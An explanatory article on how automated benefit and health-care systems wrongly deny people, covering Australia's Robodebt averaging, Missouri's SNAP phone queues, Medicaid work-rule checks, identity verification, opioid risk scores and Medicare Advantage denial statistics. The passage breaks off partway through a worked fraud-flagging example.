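### An average replaces the pay record

Australia's welfare agency calculates benefits by the fortnight, while the tax office holds income figures for the year. From 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the agency compared the tax office's figures with the income people had reported. If the tax office's figure was higher, the agency asked the person to explain the difference. If the person didn't give a satisfactory answer, the program divided the income evenly over the period of employment, often assumed to be the whole year, and calculated a debt.

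For example, suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and claims a benefit. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including those in which she had no income.

Under a simplified benefit rule, a person with no income receives A$600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The woman correctly receives A$600. But the program uses an assumed income of A$1,000, so it subtracts half of the A$850 above the threshold, or A$425, and calculates that she was entitled to only A$175. Over 13 fortnights, this produces an apparent overpayment of 13 × A$425 = A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

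The average also understates her income for the months she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error does not help her. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the calculation would have been correct. The method fails for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits for part of a year. MiDAS produced a similar error by spreading a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks.

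The division was correct each time, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. The agency also made recipients responsible for disproving debts, and some had to find payslips that were several years old. In a 2019 court case, the government conceded that an average alone could not establish a debt.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

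### The phone queue decides

People can also lose benefits even when the eligibility rules in the software are correct. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 42 million Americans buy food each month, requires applicants to complete an interview. Missouri told applicants to phone within five days rather than scheduling their interviews, and they had to complete the interview within 30 days of applying. About half of the state's denials were procedural denials for missed interviews, according to *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026).

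Many applicants had tried to call. One plaintiff in *Holmes v. Knodell* dialed ten times in three days. A federal judge ruled in that case that Missouri had violated procedural due process, the right to fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Daw and colleagues know of no earlier ruling that an operational system such as a call center violated this right.

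The researchers used the state's daily reports from four call centers between September 2021 and December 2023. Callers gave up or lost their connection on 54.5% of calls. At one center, about 52 staff worked nine-hour days and spent 22 minutes on each call, so they could answer roughly 1,280 of the about 2,930 calls the center received each day. Callers who got through had typically waited almost two hours.

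People who need food usually call again after hanging up, but Erlang-A, the usual formula for staffing a call center, assumes they never do, so it treats hang-ups as shortening the queue. In the researchers' model, a caller who gives up may return within hours, return after several days or leave for good. Some callers who get through must call again because a document is missing, and successful applicants return six months later to renew. Using the model, the researchers estimate that only about 620 of the center's 2,930 daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits.

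For an overloaded center, the model has a simple formula for the number of people lost for good each day:

lost = λ − cμ₊ × γ/(γ + δ)

Here λ is the number of new applicants a day, c is the number of staff, and μ₊ is the number of successful calls each completes a day. People on benefits leave the program at rate γ and return to renew at rate δ, so the fraction is the share of successful calls that do not lead to a later renewal call. If 100 people apply each day, staff complete 120 successful calls, and half of those lead to a renewal, then 100 − 60 = 40 people are lost each day. Halving δ would raise the fraction from one-half to two-thirds and cut the loss to 20 people a day.

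Missouri estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to answer calls promptly. According to the model, Missouri could achieve the same improvement with no extra staff if calls were 75% shorter or if people renewed yearly instead of every six months. With 50 extra staff, calls would need to be half as long. But very short interviews could introduce new errors, and yearly renewal might require a change in federal policy.

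The exact numbers are uncertain because the reports did not track repeat callers. Daw and colleagues tested a range of assumptions about who calls back and chose the number of new applicants that best matched the recorded waits. The comparisons between options are more reliable than the predicted waits.

In Missouri, whether an applicant gets food aid depends partly on luck in reaching someone by phone, a problem called *emergent arbitrariness*. That luck results from how demand, staffing and repeat calls interact, so the state has no single faulty rule to remove. In an earlier Michigan case, *Barry v. Lyon*, an automated match had added an eligibility condition that federal law did not allow, and the state could fix the problem by removing the match. Letting applicants choose when to call isn't necessarily a problem if there are enough staff to answer. Approvals rose by 6% in a Los Angeles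 experiment with flexible interviews.

### Automated checks for Medicaid's work rules

States are now automating a much larger set of checks. A 2025 federal law requires many adults on Medicaid to work or volunteer 80 hours a month or attend school at least half-time. The rule applies only in states that expanded Medicaid to more adults, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026). Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the rule to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Supporters argue that it will help people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years.

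States were due to start ending coverage in January 2027 but may now wait until July 2027. They have until December 11, 2026 to decide whether to wait, according to *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026). Nebraska started early, with new applicants in May 2026 and existing members that July.

Nebraska's system first checks data the state already has for proof that a person meets Medicaid's work requirement. A monthly income of $580 is enough, since that is what 80 hours of work pays at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The system also searches medical records for signs that a person is too ill to work. Staff request documents only if these checks fail. Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, said the checks settle about 74% of cases, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the man launching Trump’s Medicaid work requirements months early*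 (2026).

The income check is simple, but illness is harder to identify. Nebraska looks for a serious diagnosis and evidence of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. Gonshorowski criticized other states' lists for including items as minor as wrist splints, but a narrower list will miss more people who cannot work. Amy Behnke, head of the state's association of health centers, said that the system checks only the main diagnosis for each visit, according to PBS News' *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*. If a cancer patient sees a doctor about a cough, the record of that visit may not show the cancer. Someone new to Medicaid may have no claims to search.

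Nebraska DHHS's *Medically Frail and SUD Treatment Program Exemptions* describes the use of medical codes as consistent and objective, and sets out a plan to replace people's own declarations with more automated checks. This would reduce false claims of illness but also remove a way for people to supply facts missing from their records.

Nebraska's first results, published in September, showed that at least 1,090 people had lost Medicaid coverage or been refused it, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Among existing members who lost coverage at renewal, 92% had not supplied information the state requested. Among new applicants refused for a clear reason, 84% were refused on procedural grounds. Another 4,434 applicants could not enroll for "any other reason", a category the state had not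 explained. If it includes missing paperwork, the number of procedural denials could be several times higher.

These figures do not show how many of the people met the work rule, because some who did not reply may not have qualified. Procedural terminations were also common before the rule began. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that they made up 53% of the state's Medicaid disenrollments in its data, which covered a different group of people. The work-rule results suggest that data checks can spare people paperwork. Of the 2,449 members who kept coverage because they met the activity requirement, 97% had enough income to pass the $580 test.

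Gonshorowski told Tradeoffs that the number of appeals would be the "ultimate bellwether" of whether the state had the process right. But many people who are wrongly denied never appeal, so a low number would be weak evidence that the state's decisions were accurate.

Technology companies see a large market in these checks. In January 2026 ten of them pledged discounts and free services worth $600 million, according to HHS's *Medicaid Technology Companies Pledge $600M in Savings* (2026). CMS's *Pledges from Medicaid Technology Companies* (2026) lists the offers:

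- Deloitte will make the main changes to the eligibility systems it supports for a fixed $2 million per state. It also offers a tool that searches several sources of data.
- Gainwell charges $2 million for its system, plus $50 a year for each member the system has to verify.
- Optum will provide its software license free through 2028, with discounted installation and operation.
- Maximus offers a mobile app in which people can record their hours or apply for an exemption.
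- Conduent offers an "AI Driven" tool that identifies applications at high risk of fraud, for $2 million per state.

The offers cover prices and features, and none includes a target for wrongful denials. CMS says it does not endorse the products and has not determined that they meet federal requirements.

The discounts may also be smaller than they appear. Company estimates for five states totaled at least $45.6 million, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. In Iowa, Accenture's estimate rose from $7 million for an earlier state plan to $20.3 million for the federal law's broader changes. Vermont could not use Optum's discounted module without moving to a new system. Federal taxpayers pay 90% of the cost of developing state eligibility systems, so states have less reason to bargain.

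The rules also changed while companies were writing the software. Federal regulations issued in June disrupted months of work on state computer systems, according to health experts and advocates in *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026). In 2027 people can declare that they are too ill to work, but from 2028 they will have to provide proof.

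States must also start checking millions of adults' eligibility twice a year. In the Missouri model, more frequent renewals increase both calls and procedural denials. Automated renewals could prevent many of those calls, but people with incomplete records will still need help. When a Tradeoffs producer tested Nebraska's Medicaid helpline, she called several times before reaching a person, waited about 30 minutes and was disconnected once.

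## How identity checks and risk scores refuse access

The people Missouri refused over missed interviews had already applied, but an identity check can stop someone earlier. A woman who lost her job may meet every condition for unemployment pay, but the agency may never consider her claim if a program can't match her selfie to her driver's license. A prescription risk score can have a similar effect in a clinic or pharmacy if staff react to a high score before they ask about the patient's pain.

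### Matching a face to a document

In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. The software checks that the document looks genuine, that the selfie shows a live person rather than a picture of one, and that the two faces match.

The program converts each of the two faces into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score from the lists. If the score reaches a set threshold, the program accepts the faces as the same person. Two photographs of one person differ because people age and the light changes, while two strangers may look alike. The scores of rightful users and impostors therefore overlap, and no threshold separates them completely.

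The false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold. The false match rate is the share of mismatched pairs that reach it. Raising the threshold lowers the second rate and raises the first, as in this invented example:

| Threshold | Rightful users refused, per 1,000 | Impostors accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 2 |

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are impostors. At a setting of 0.60, the program stops 98 impostors and refuses 99 rightful users. At 0.70, it stops almost all 100 impostors but refuses 396 rightful users, so about four in five refusals are wrongful. The stricter setting makes more sense during a wave of organized fraud. If half the applicants were impostors, the 0.70 setting would stop 90 more impostors than the 0.60 setting and refuse 150 more rightful users.

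Errors also add up across checks. If the document, liveness and face checks each wrongly refuse 2% of rightful users, and the errors are independent, 5.9% of rightful users fail at least one check (1 − 0.98³). In practice the errors often fall on the same people, since a poor camera spoils the photographs of both the document and the face. This overlap lowers the total share of users refused, but it also means that people who fail once are likely to fail again when they retry.

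### A test of five products

The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, which more than 100 million people use to sign in to government websites. The agency recruited people across the country to test commercial identity checks. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyzes results from the 3,991 people who completed the study. Each used their own phone to photograph their identity card and face for five products, in random order. The study gives the products animal names.

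| Product | Rightful users refused | Margin for group differences | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, refused more often |
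| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

These rates are higher than a laboratory test of face matching alone would give, because they include failures caused by bad photographs, rejected documents or unsuccessful liveness checks. Laboratory tests usually run the matching program on an existing set of images.

The researchers called a product equitable if every group's refusal rate stayed within a margin around the product's average. They estimated the margin by repeatedly resampling the participants. The test is lenient when the margin is wide. Badger, for example, could have refused 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, and three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for that group.

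The study may also understate the errors, since it left out people who gave up partway through, some for technical reasons. It did not report how well the products caught impostors, so Marmot's low refusal rate might be due to looser checks. The researchers argue that even a 10% error rate has to be weighed against the alternatives. In-person checks are less convenient, and checks that rely on a name, birth date and Social Security number are easier to cheat.

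GSA called the results preliminary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). The study does not name the vendors, so an agency cannot use it to avoid the product that refused half its legitimate users.

### Fingerprints and food rations in India

India's Aadhaar system gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. In many states, a member of a household collecting subsidized grain must scan a fingerprint at the ration shop. The scanner sends the print to a central database, which returns a yes or no. The check can fail because manual work has worn down the person's fingerprints, because the shop has no signal, or because nobody has linked the family's ration card to an Aadhaar number.

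In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the checks in the state of Jharkhand, where the government agreed to introduce them in a random order across 132 sub-districts. This let the researchers compare similar places with and without the machines.

The fingerprint requirement did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing before it reached households, and it slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number before the trial received 10% less than similar households elsewhere. Their main obstacle was linking the number, an administrative step that a more accurate fingerprint reader would not have removed.

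The government later used the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and sent less to shops that should have had grain left over. Losses then fell sharply, but households also received less. Some shopkeepers had presumably sold the missing grain long before, so their customers bore part of the cut. This second reform had no randomized comparison of its own, so its effects are less certain than those of the fingerprint check.

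### California's unemployment lockouts

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) added selfie checks to its unemployment system in 2020 to combat fraud, using the identity company ID.me. By January 2021, officials had confirmed at least $11.4 billion in fraudulent payments since March 2020, according to LAist (2021).

In October 2020, ID.me automatically verified only 64% of applicants, and some people waited more than an hour to reach its call center, according to the Assembly Democratic Caucus' *1.57 million claims unresolved* (2020). The other 36% included impostors, so 36% was not the wrongful denial rate. LAist reported that a state audit found the new process let California's Employment Development Department (EDD) handle more than 90% of applications automatically but was also a barrier to many legitimate applicants.

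Around the end of 2020, EDD suspended 1.4 million claims that it suspected of fraud. It gave claimants 10 days to prove their identity, then extended the deadline to 30 days when the verification system could not keep up. Their benefits remained suspended in the meantime, as ABC7 reported.

EDD sent 1.1 million of these people to verify their identity online. By February 18, 2021, about 409,000 had succeeded and 71,000 had given up or failed, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. EDD knew or suspected that 67,000 claims were fraudulent. Another 454,000 people had never opened the email.

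EDD could not tell which of those 454,000 were criminals who had moved on and which were honest workers whose email had gone to a spam folder. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises California's legislature, later found that more than 600,000 people with legitimate claims had unfrozen their accounts after weeks without pay. That is nearly 200,000 more than had verified by February, and more than half of the 1.1 million people EDD had told to verify their identity. EDD could not have learned this from its own monitoring because, according to the California State Auditor, it did not assess whether its fraud tools worked.

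There is evidence that identity checks reduce fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* uses 35 million debit card transactions to compare states that adopted identity checks at different times in 2020 and 2021. The checks cut payments to suspicious cards by 27% and left other cards largely unaffected. The researchers had to infer which cards were suspicious from how people used them, and the average for other cards could hide a small number of honest people who lost all their benefits. Still, the result suggests that identity checks, which are much more targeted than California's mass freeze, can reduce fraud without reducing benefits for most recipients.

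In August 2025, EDD began moving new applicants to an identity check by the company Socure that runs in the background. The check compares the applicant's address, phone number and email with other data, and considers the type of device and whether the internet connection is foreign or domestic, according to Route Fifty's *California rolls out AI-powered ID verification for benefits* (2025). Only people who fail this check now have to send ID.me a selfie and documents.

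EDD (2026) reported that more than 415,000 people had verified their identity through Socure by July 2026, and that over 80% of customers finished within seconds. Most applicants therefore avoid the face check and its errors. EDD did not report how many of the remaining people were legitimate or how long they waited. A failed background check can also be harder to understand than a failed face check. Someone can retake a blurred selfie, but a person who has just moved, changed phone numbers or applied from a relative's house abroad may not know what caused the failure.

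### A risk score for pain patients

US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids and sedatives, and many require doctors to check them before prescribing. Bamboo Health runs many of these databases and sells NarxCare, software that turns a patient's history into scores from 000 to 999. By the company's count, more than 20 states use NarxCare, though some published estimates are more than twice as high.

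NarxCare produces separate scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and one for the risk of a fatal overdose. Doctors can see them next to a patient's height, weight and allergies, according to *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023). Pharmacists at some national chains see them too. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an elevated score appeared on the screen when Bobby Mukkamala, a Michigan surgeon, made the legally required database check before prescribing painkillers for use after an operation.

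The overdose score comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights facts about a patient and combines them into a probability. These facts include opioid doses over various periods and the number of doctors and pharmacies involved. Bamboo Health trained the model on data from more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 patients of similar age and sex who had not.

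Seeing many doctors can be a sign of serious illness as well as of collecting prescriptions to misuse or sell. Buonora and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of patients who met a common definition of "doctor-and-pharmacy shopping" had cancer. A patient at a group practice may appear to have several prescribers because colleagues cover for one another, a patient advocate said in Awesome Capital's *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025), a repost of a Medscape Medical News article. *Fighting Addiction or Denying Care?* describes a case in which drugs for a patient's pets raised the patient's risk score.

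Supporters and critics of NarxCare draw on the same study, which compared NarxCare scores in Ohio and Indiana with patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. Bamboo Health (2022) quotes the study's conclusion that the tool is an effective "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". Buonora and colleagues point to the scores' false positive rate of 17% and false negative rate of 13%. Patients in severe pain and those who were disabled, retired, widowed or on leave were the most likely to get falsely high scores. Because the study used self-reported drug use, it cannot show how well the scores predict overdoses.

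Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild Bamboo Health's overdose model from the company's published description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The company had reported a precision of 0.75, meaning three in four patients the model flagged were true cases. The rebuilt models reached only 0.01 to 0.32, even with more advanced methods and added data on patients' neighborhoods.

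The gap does not prove that NarxCare is inaccurate. California's database does not record overdoses, so the researchers used it to predict who would receive medication for opioid addiction, while they used the claims data to predict a broader set of opioid-related harms. They suggest that Bamboo Health may use undisclosed inputs or data preparation, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without access to the model.

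A rival score built into Epic, a widely used medical records system, has a different weakness in that it missed most of the patients it was meant to identify. *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. Of the 2,362 who had an overdose or an opioid addiction diagnosis, Epic's model had flagged only 185, or about 8%, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*. The article also gives a 99.7% success rate for identifying low-risk patients, but a program that called every patient low-risk would have been right about as often.

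No one knows how often scores cause doctors to refuse treatment. The evidence is mostly individual accounts, such as that of Kathryn, whose doctor's practice dropped her after a high score. She saw only one other physician, a psychiatrist who prescribed a sedative for post-traumatic stress disorder, according to a WIRED article in the AI Incident Database. Combining such sedatives with opioids is risky, so her score may have had some basis, but it was a poor reason to leave her without a doctor. Abruptly reducing a patient's opioids or ending their care can itself raise the risk of overdose, Buonora and colleagues note.

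Bamboo Health says that the scores should assist doctors rather than replace their judgment, that it gives clients information about its algorithms, and that Congress exempted this kind of software from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration. But *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company said in its marketing materials that scores should not be the basis for clinical decisions, yet recommended specific actions for different score ranges in its user guides.

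McElfresh and colleagues contrast NarxCare with STORM, a risk model that the Veterans Health Administration built for its own patients. STORM shows the reasons for a score and suggests ways to make treatment safer. Its developers tested it on more than 1.1 million veterans. It predicts less well for older, female and non-white veterans. In a randomized trial that Kiersten Strombotne and colleagues published in 2022, veterans whose scores triggered a mandatory case review had about 22% lower odds of dying over the next four months. The benefit came from reviewing patients' care, so the trial does not support using a score alone to refuse a prescription.

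### Ways around a failed check

An agency can reduce the harm by accepting the application before it checks identity. Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023) reports that the US Labor Department requires this for unemployment claims, so that a person who fails the check receives a formal denial and can appeal. Michele Evermore, a former department official, told Route Fifty that states may verify identity but must not make the check "the front door that makes the decision". However, the Beeck Center's *New Dataset* found that 46 of 53 state and territorial agencies required people to create an online account before they could file.

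A staffed alternative helps people whom the software can't recognize. EDD lets them apply by phone or on paper, and its staff make the final decision. The Labor Department has also arranged for people to prove their identity at post offices. Nearly 2,300 people in Texas used the department's verification services after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 (US Department of Labor, 2024). Staff need other evidence to consider and the power to approve, because an employee who can only ask for another selfie will repeat the software's mistake. A helpline is also of little use if callers have to wait two hours.

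Another remedy is temporary access while the check is pending. If a Medicaid applicant otherwise qualifies but government records do not confirm their citizenship, the state must usually cover them for 90 days while they find proof. Medicaid programs that require prior authorization for a drug must also allow a 72-hour supply in an emergency.

If EDD had kept paying for the first 30 days, more than 600,000 legitimate claimants would have avoided the worst of the freeze, but EDD would also have paid many impostors. Temporary payments to new applicants are riskier than payments to people with a long record of ordinary payments, because a criminal group can file thousands of false claims and collect the first payment on each. An agency can limit its losses by capping the amount.

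Hospitals use a faster remedy called "break-the-glass." Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in the emergency room and the system blocks the doctor from opening a restricted psychiatric record. The doctor clicks through a warning, enters a reason and sees the record at once. The system logs the access, and a privacy officer can later check whether it was justified. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency.

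An override button works in a hospital because the hospital knows who the doctor is and can discipline them for snooping. An unemployment agency cannot offer the same button to an anonymous applicant, but it could let a named employee release a payment after a failed face match and then audit the decision. An override would add little to NarxCare, since doctors can already prescribe despite a high score. They often hold back because they fear an investigation.

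An override also needs a limit on how often people use it. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital in 2006 and found that staff used the override routinely. Many gave uninformative or ready-made reasons, and the log was too large to audit for misuse. The problem is harder in India, where the government told states in 2017 not to refuse anyone rations over a failed fingerprint check. The shopkeeper is best placed to grant that override, but the check was partly meant to prevent theft by shopkeepers.

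## Counting wrongful denials

After California froze unemployment claims, more than 600,000 claimants proved their identities, so the state learned how many of the frozen claims were legitimate. Operators seldom get such a count, because nobody rechecks most denials. People appeal only a minority of denials, and the appealed cases aren't a random sample. Someone with a strong case or a persistent doctor is more likely to appeal than someone who is very ill or did not understand the denial letter.

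Regulators could measure the rate of wrongful denials but usually don't. CMS audits some Medicare Advantage insurers every year and reviews a sample of their denials, but it does not calculate what share were wrongful, according to HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

### The range for 2024

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, a share known as the overturn rate.

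4.1 million × 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 380,000 reversals

These reversals make up 9.3% of all denials. Another 2.2% of denials survived an appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%.

Suppose that every reversal corrected a wrongful denial and that every denial that survived an appeal was right. The total then depends on *u*, the wrongful share of the denials that nobody appealed:

wrongful share of all denials = 9.3% + 88.5% × *u*

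| Wrongful share of unappealed denials (*u*) | Wrongful share of all denials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 53.5% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

The share of denials that were wrong is 80.7% if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, and 9.3% if all the unappealed denials were right. The appeal figures don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Wrongful denials make up between 0.7% and 7.5% of all requests, including the approved ones.

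Some evidence supports treating denials that survive an appeal as correct. In Medicare Advantage, when an insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. These reviewers decided only 3% of cases in the patient's favor, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals*. But many of those cases involved extras such as dental care, so the figure may not hold for hospital or nursing care.

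The same arithmetic applies to care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG collected figures for June 2024 from 19 companies that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026). The first two columns below come from KFF's summary of the results, and the last two are calculated from them using the assumptions above.

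| Type of facility | Denials appealed | Overturn rate | Lowest possible wrongful share | Highest possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for long-term hospitals, but the minimum share of denials that were wrongful is only four points higher, because fewer people appealed nursing facility denials. Still, when insurers reverse 95% of the denials that people appeal, it is hard to believe they were right in nearly all the cases that nobody appealed.

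### Why insurers reverse themselves

Even the 9.3% may include denials that were not mistakes. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal.

Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a spinal injection because the patient's file contains no record of physical therapy. If the record was in another clinic's files, she met the criteria and the denial was wrongful, although the reviewer could not have known it. If she completed the therapy between the denial and the appeal, the first decision was correct. When the appeal succeeds, the statistics count either case as a reversal.

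Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to the patient. KFF notes that a plan's star rating suffers if an independent reviewer overrules the insurer, so reversing a denial can be safer than defending it. An insurer that expects few appeals can concede most of them at little expense. Some reversed denials may therefore have been correct under the rules.

Missing documents do not explain every reversal, though. HHS OIG's 2022 report describes an insurer that refused Botox for a patient with incontinence on the grounds that it had no information about earlier use of the drug, even though that information was already in the file.

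### The "90% error rate"

The lawsuit over nH Predict, naviHealth's forecasting program, made an overturn rate famous as an error rate. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knows the model has "a 90% error rate". They base this on another allegation, that insurers or federal administrative judges reverse more than 90% of denials on appeal. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but are not asserting it from direct knowledge.

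The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, where appeals are much rarer than in Medicare Advantage. If it described the same denials as the 90% reversal rate, 2 of every 1,000 denials would be appealed and 1.8 would be reversed. Those 1.8 would be the only known errors, and the 998 denials that nobody appealed would remain unexamined.

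An overturn rate also does not measure the model's accuracy, because a denial reflects both the forecast and what staff did with it. nH Predict forecasts how many days of care a patient will need. To find its error rate, a researcher would have to compare its forecasts with the care patients turned out to need, including patients whose insurer never cut them off.

A newer figure supports the plaintiffs on how often appeals succeed. In June 2024, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed denials of nursing-facility admission, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. But most of the plaintiffs' complaints concern payments that stopped during a stay. Patients appeal those decisions to an independent Medicare contractor. One contractor, Acentra, sided with the patient in 48% of cases, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026).

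One stay can also produce several denials. Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, was in a nursing facility with her leg immobilized when UnitedHealthcare told her in September 2023 that it would stop paying. According to the complaint, the company sent a second denial on September 26, the day before she won her appeal of the first. She lost the next appeal in October and paid about $10,000 herself. Her stay counts as one success and one failure in the appeal statistics. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) reports that plans often issue new termination notices soon after a patient wins.

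Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, lost her appeal, went home and fell three days later, according to the complaint. She maintains that the denial was wrong. If she is right, the overturn rate leaves out this error, so the plaintiffs' own account implies that the rate can understate errors as well as exaggerate them.

In *The AIgorithm That Said No*, Dinerstein (2026) warns that reversal rates do not correspond directly to error rates, but a footnote in the article gives the algorithm's error rate as 80%. Dinerstein also summarizes a peer-reviewed study that found nH Predict reduced post-acute care by 13%, mostly by shortening long nursing-facility stays, with no rise in deaths or readmissions. This is evidence that some of the lost care had little value, but it does not show that the denials were correct, since a patient can qualify for therapy under Medicare's rules and survive without it.

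Michigan found that 93% of its automated unemployment fraud accusations were wrong. This is a much stronger statistic than one based only on appeals, because the state reviewed every case in the group.

### Checking a random sample

Reviewing every denial is too expensive for a large insurer, but a random sample can represent them all. HHS OIG randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, all issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies in the first week of June 2019. After it removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*.

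Coding experts first checked each case against the coverage or billing rules that the insurer had cited. If the answer depended on medical need, a physician read the records. If that physician found the care necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and decided jointly. A physician who found the care unnecessary could decide alone, so the procedure guarded better against overcounting wrongful denials than against missing them.

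HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or 1,631 of the 12,273 denied that week. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Insurers denied about 5% of prior authorization requests in 2018, so wrongful denials would have been around 0.7% of all requests. At the same weekly pace, though, the 15 companies would have wrongly denied nearly 85,000 requests in a year.

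Only 3% of the denials were both wrongful and reversed within three months, so about three-quarters of the wrongful denials still stood when HHS OIG asked for the files. Whenever someone had appealed a wrongful prior authorization denial in the sample, the insurer had reversed it, which suggests that the main weakness was that few people appealed.

Comparing the 3% with the share of denials reversed on appeal also gives a rough idea of what reversals mean. In 2018, insurers reversed about 86,000 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials on appeal, or nearly 6%. If many reversals depended on new documents, that could explain the gap between 6% and 3%. But the two figures cover different periods, and the 3% is based on only a handful of sampled cases.

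Many of the wrongful denials came from rules the insurers had added. One company refused a $112 walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's policy had no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

Of the bills that insurers refused to pay, 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules. Most of the errors in the sample happened because staff overlooked or misread something, or because software was badly programmed. In one case, the software chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist, so the therapist appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other bills.

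The audit's reviewers saw only the records that insurers submitted, and CMS's guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to determine whether some of the insurers' extra rules were allowed. Medicare has since tightened its requirements for such rules. The sample is also seven years old and was too small to compare individual companies. If 13% of denials were still wrongful in 2024, there would have been about 530,000 wrongful denials that year, but nobody has tested whether the rate stayed the same.

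In its June 2026 reports, HHS OIG counted denials and appeals but did not recheck the case files. It plans an in-depth review of sampled case files for post-acute care, according to a passage quoted by Awesome Capital (2026).

### When most flags are wrong

A percentage can also mislead when its denominator changes. Suppose an agency runs a fraud test on 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The test flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

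| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| **Not flagged** | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

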